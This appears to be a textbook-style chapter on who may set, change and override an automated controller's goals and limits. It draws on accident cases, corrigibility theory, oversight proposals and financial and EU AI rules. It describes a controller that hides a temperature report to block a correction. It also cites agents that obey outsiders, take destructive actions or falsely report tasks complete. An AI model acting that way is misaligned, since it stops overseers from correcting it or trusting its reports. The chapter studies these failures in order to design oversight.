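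Braking for one second at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so starting at once would have slowed the car by only about 6 mph in that second. The slow recognition delayed braking more than the hold did. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it often treated her as standing still. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop. This one was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact.

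Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash too. But Uber relied on a person to act in a second or less, without telling her to. It later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a crash.

### Deciding what may act without waiting

Knight's losses and the Uber crash are both arguments for faster protection, because in each case a fast system did its task while its safeguards depended on people to act. It makes much more sense to slow a controller's potentially harmful actions than its protective ones.

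Many actions can do either, so a designer has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of a false automatic response, r the rate of harm from a real fault and T the time a person needs to respond. Acting automatically is better when:

p × r × T > (1 − p) × F

This applies the earlier rule for false and missed stops, but replaces the cost of a missed stop with the harm done while waiting. Suppose 9% of the hall's alarms are real, a false shutdown costs $1,000 and a real fault costs $1,000 a minute. Shutting down automatically then costs an average of $910 per alarm in false stops, while waiting costs an average of $90 per alarm for each minute. The two costs are equal at about ten minutes, so the company should ask a person first if one reliably answers within that time, and otherwise let the software act.

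If the software instead only suspends new computing jobs, and doing so by mistake costs $50, it should act without waiting for a person who would take more than about 30 seconds to respond. Someone can then decide whether to shut the hall down, provided that suspending new jobs holds the temperature in the meantime.

The calculation assumes that the person decides correctly and that the automatic response stops the harm at once. It also requires a realistic value for F, which for MCAS on the 737 MAX included the loss of the aircraft. A response that dangerous needs better evidence than one sensor can provide, even when there is little time.

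## Who may change the goal and the limits

The server company will have to revise the controller's instructions as it installs new servers, electricity prices change and inspections find unexpected damage. If the controller could revise them itself, or prevent people from revising them, the company would lose control of the goal it had chosen.

### Three powers

People can set a controller's objective, change its limits and thresholds while it runs, or override a single action. The company should treat these as separate powers, because mistakes in using them differ in how far they reach. An override affects one action and may have to happen within minutes. A new objective affects every later action, but it can usually wait a few days while someone checks it. A sensible division for the server hall would be:

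| Power | Example | Who holds it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Raising the weight on overheating | Management, advised by the designer | Before the change, with a trial on past data |
| Changing a limit or threshold | Raising the shutdown threshold from 29.9 to 30.2 °C | An engineer, with a second engineer's approval | Before the change, with a written reason and an expiry date |
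| Overriding one action | Restarting a cooling unit that the controller switched off | The supervisor on shift | Afterwards, from the log |

The expiry date matters because small exceptions add up. Seven increases of 0.3 °C would raise the shutdown threshold from 29.9 °C to the 32 °C limit if nobody reversed them. FINRA's *Market Access*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends that firms document why they adjust a trading threshold and make sure that it returns to its old value after a temporary adjustment.

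Repeated overrides can also amount to a change of policy. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The company should therefore count overrides as well as review them one by one.

The controller needs none of these powers over its own instructions. It may choose settings within the bounds people have set, so it needs permission to read the file that contains those bounds, but not to edit it.

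### How revision helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted quantities assumes a fixed objective, but they also studied what happens when a person can revise it. At regular intervals, the person sees what the robot has done and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. Each objective can still name only some of the things the person values.

Revising the goal at intervals does not by itself protect a person from loss. Between two reviews, the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the goal leaves out for a tiny gain in something the goal includes, so she could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute the goal leaves out only as far as needed to increase one the goal includes.

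The person then has to name the attributes that matter most at the moment. The model measures this by sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute, U is the person's utility and C measures the use of shared resources. Sensitivity is roughly how much the person gains when the attribute receives slightly more of those resources.

If the robot's objective includes the most sensitive attributes and weights them as the person it works for does, then within some region around the current state, any gain in the robot's score also benefits her. As long as the robot cannot leave this region before the next review, she is better off after each interval in which its score rises. The distance it can travel is its speed multiplied by the time between reviews, so a robot that works twice as fast needs reviews twice as often.

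Take the earlier example of three goods that share a budget of 3, where true utility is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose the robot moves 0.1 units an hour from the unnamed good to the two named ones, split evenly:

| Time of first review | Unnamed good | Each named good | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 5 hours | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 hours | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
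| 19 hours | 0.1 | 1.45 | −1.56 |

If the person first reviews the robot's work after more than about 17.3 hours, she is worse off than if she had never started it. With a robot ten times as fast, she has about 1.7 hours. In this model she can still repair the damage after a late review by naming the neglected good and having the robot move resources back, but the company couldn't do that with ruined servers.

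The guarantee also covers only improvement, and it can stop holding before the person reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that she can reach that state by combining revision of the objective with a robot that leaves unnamed attributes unchanged, if each objective names the most and least sensitive attributes. They acknowledge that both parts are hard to build.

The proofs assume that another unit of an attribute is never worth more than the one before. They also assume that the person sees the true state and knows her own sensitivities. In the server hall, monthly revisions would not help if the company had no new information about wear. Finally, the robot must not hinder the revision.

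### Why a controller might resist

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, including by changing its objective. An ordinary optimiser has an incentive to resist, because it scores every plan by its current objective, including plans in which someone replaces that objective.

Suppose the cooling controller minimises electricity use and runs the hall at 33 °C, which takes 76 kWh an hour. It predicts that the supervisor will read tomorrow's temperature report and add a limit of 27 °C, which would raise electricity use to 100 kWh an hour. Preventing the change would save 24 kWh an hour, or 17,280 kWh over a 30-day month. If the controller can withhold the report using less electricity than that, withholding it scores higher than sending it. The new limit would be better for the company, but the controller's objective doesn't include that benefit.

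As in the off-switch game, a controller can interfere with a correction if it can predict the correction and take an action that affects it. A thermostat can't do either, but an AI agent might predict a correction by reading its owner's messages and affect it by editing files.

A designer could try to cancel the incentive by crediting the controller with 17,280 kWh if the revision goes ahead. If the credit is too small, the controller still gains by blocking the revision, and if it is too large, the controller gains by provoking one, perhaps by overheating the hall. Even an exact credit gives the controller no reason to repair the link that carries new instructions if it breaks.

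An enforced restriction is simpler. An explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that they cannot override. Write protection on the objective would be one example. It wouldn't stop the controller from withholding the temperature report, so the company also needs a source of information that the controller cannot alter.

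### Tracking and tracing

Someone can hold all three powers and still not be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite the case of a person whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but they apply their account to driverless cars too. It has two necessary conditions:

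- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A system can produce the right results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It worked on its test photographs, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The cooling controller set only to minimise electricity use fails the condition more clearly, because it would act the same way whether or not the company cared about its servers.

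Tracing requires the same person to understand the system's limitations and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limitations but think that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the condition, because each group meets only one part of it.

Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road where cyclists have separate lanes.

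Meeting both conditions does not ensure good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack meets both. The definition also does not specify whose reasons count. They suggest that a driverless car should follow society's traffic rules rather than an individual driver's interpretation of them, but other cases would need their own arguments.

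### Oversight fixed in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) argues that people who use AI agents must do more of their oversight before the agent acts. Approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating, but people who check only the overall results may discover harm too late.

In one example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single decision.

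Baum and colleagues propose that she write a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content. The examples here are illustrations:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages and schedule meetings |
| Authorisation boundaries | Never forward an unpublished manuscript |
| Considerations | Supervising students matters more than press interviews |
| Escalation triggers | Ask before declining a student for the second time |

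She then lets the agent work, inspects the record and revises the agenda. This resembles the periodic revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that in the model the person already knows what she values. Here, she may not realize how much student meetings matter to her until the agent has declined them.

This works only if the software meets three requirements. It must be able to represent reasons with exceptions, because a closed list of rules won't cover every case. People must be able to read its records, which they couldn't do with a million machine-written justifications. A revision must take effect soon enough for inspectors to see its results at the next inspection.

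Baum and colleagues also hold that the research leader must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong. Answering means giving reasons, which may show that the agenda was sound or that she had a good excuse, so she isn't necessarily to blame. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer too.

This is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has shown that an agent would follow such an agenda reliably. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet their requirements, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until the agents do. They also limit the account to one person who directs one or more agents, so a company would have to work out how several people can share the role.

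### The supervisor who cannot follow

Both accounts have to deal with a supervisor who is formally in charge but can't follow what is happening. Bainbridge explained why automation tends to produce such supervisors:

- Skills fade without practice. A former expert who takes over may set the process swinging around its target, as a beginner would.
- Understanding the current state takes time. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, and an emergency rarely allows that.
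- Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

The supervisor also can't check decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and takes more factors into account than she can. She can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge observes that if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it has given her "an impossible task".

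Such a supervisor cannot be the person who satisfies the tracing condition. The system might still satisfy it, because one engineer who understands the controller and accepts responsibility for it is enough, but that engineer may be asleep when the cooling fails. The company should therefore apply the condition to each power separately, so that whoever is expected to override the controller at night understands it well enough to know when to.

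Deciding in advance how to oversee a controller helps because the supervisor no longer has to follow its every action. But inspection can become another vigilance task, since she may have to read weeks of records in which almost nothing is wrong. Bainbridge also points out that people learn how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. A supervisor who stops running the process may therefore gradually get worse at setting its goals and limits.

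Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she requires reliable automatic protection. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

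### Two legal rules

US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including those that let customers trade through them. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) states that the risk controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker must also restrict access to its trading systems to authorised people and make sure surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

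A customer who wants to trade more has a reason to loosen a limit, so it makes sense for someone else to control it. The exceptions are consistent with this reasoning. According to the National Law Review, a broker may hand certain regulatory controls to a client by contract only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply the controls, and isn't trading for its own account. A broker may use another company's software, but it must investigate how the software works and keep exclusive control of it.

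A firm can have legal control over its limits without understanding them. FINRA reports that some firms relied on vendors' tools without knowing how the controls worked. Some let a trading venue set their limits for fixed-income orders, and some weren't sure what their own thresholds were.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* instead focuses on what overseers must be able to do. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the passages that Baum and colleagues quote, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

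Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws.

| Power | Rule 15c3-5 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Changing limits | The broker, with limited exceptions | Not assigned |
| Overriding one action | The broker's controls block prohibited orders | Overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system |

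An inspector can check compliance with the US rule partly by finding out who can change a number. Checking whether an overseer understands an AI system, which is the problem Bainbridge described, is harder. A good rule for the server hall would name who may change each limit and require a test of whether that person understands it.

For certain systems that identify people, Article 14 of the EU AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

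It is less clear when changing a system's purpose makes someone legally responsible for it. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the duties of its provider. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda for an agent could count as such a modification.

### Whether agents keep to their authority

These arrangements work only if the controller respects them. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and others, who tried to make working AI agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, which in effect let outsiders set the goal. Others disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions or reported a task as complete when it wasn't. False reports of completion especially hinder revision, because the supervisor may see no reason to change anything.

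The study was designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work. But both the study and the prompt injection attacks described earlier show that outsiders can redirect an agent, which is a good reason to enforce the most important boundaries through permissions rather than rely on the agent to respect them.

### When people use their powers badly

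People may also use these powers badly. They choose bad goals, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did, and relax limits that get in their way. They also disagree, and Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable people could write different agendas for the same agent. A controller that refused foolish changes might therefore seem safer than one that accepted every change.

Suppose 80% of the company's revisions are improvements worth 10 each, and 20% are mistakes that cost 10 each. A controller that accepts every revision gains the company an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A controller that accepts only the revisions its own objective favours gains 8 if that objective is right. If its objective is wrong in a way that reverses its judgement, it blocks the improvements and accepts the mistakes, for an average of −2. With a probability q that the objective is wrong, the average is:

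8 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 8 − 10q

This is more than 6 only if q is below 20%, so refusing is better only if the controller is less likely to be wrong than the people revising it. The calculation also overstates the case for refusing, because it treats each revision separately. People can reverse a bad revision after they see its effects, but a faulty controller that blocks corrections stays faulty.

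Restricting what any one person can change is safer. The supervisor on shift could lower the shutdown threshold immediately, but raising it would require approval from two people, neither of whom is rewarded for saving electricity. If the existing threshold is too low and causes three false stops a day at $1,000 each, a two-day wait for approval costs $6,000. The company may accept that cost to avoid a hasty change that could ruin $100,000 worth of servers.

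The company also needs a rule for disagreements, because the controller has to run on some threshold while people argue. If management wants 30.2 °C and the insurer wants 29.5 °C, the company could use the lower value until a named person decides. That person should also hear from those who would bear the losses, such as customers whose data is on the servers.
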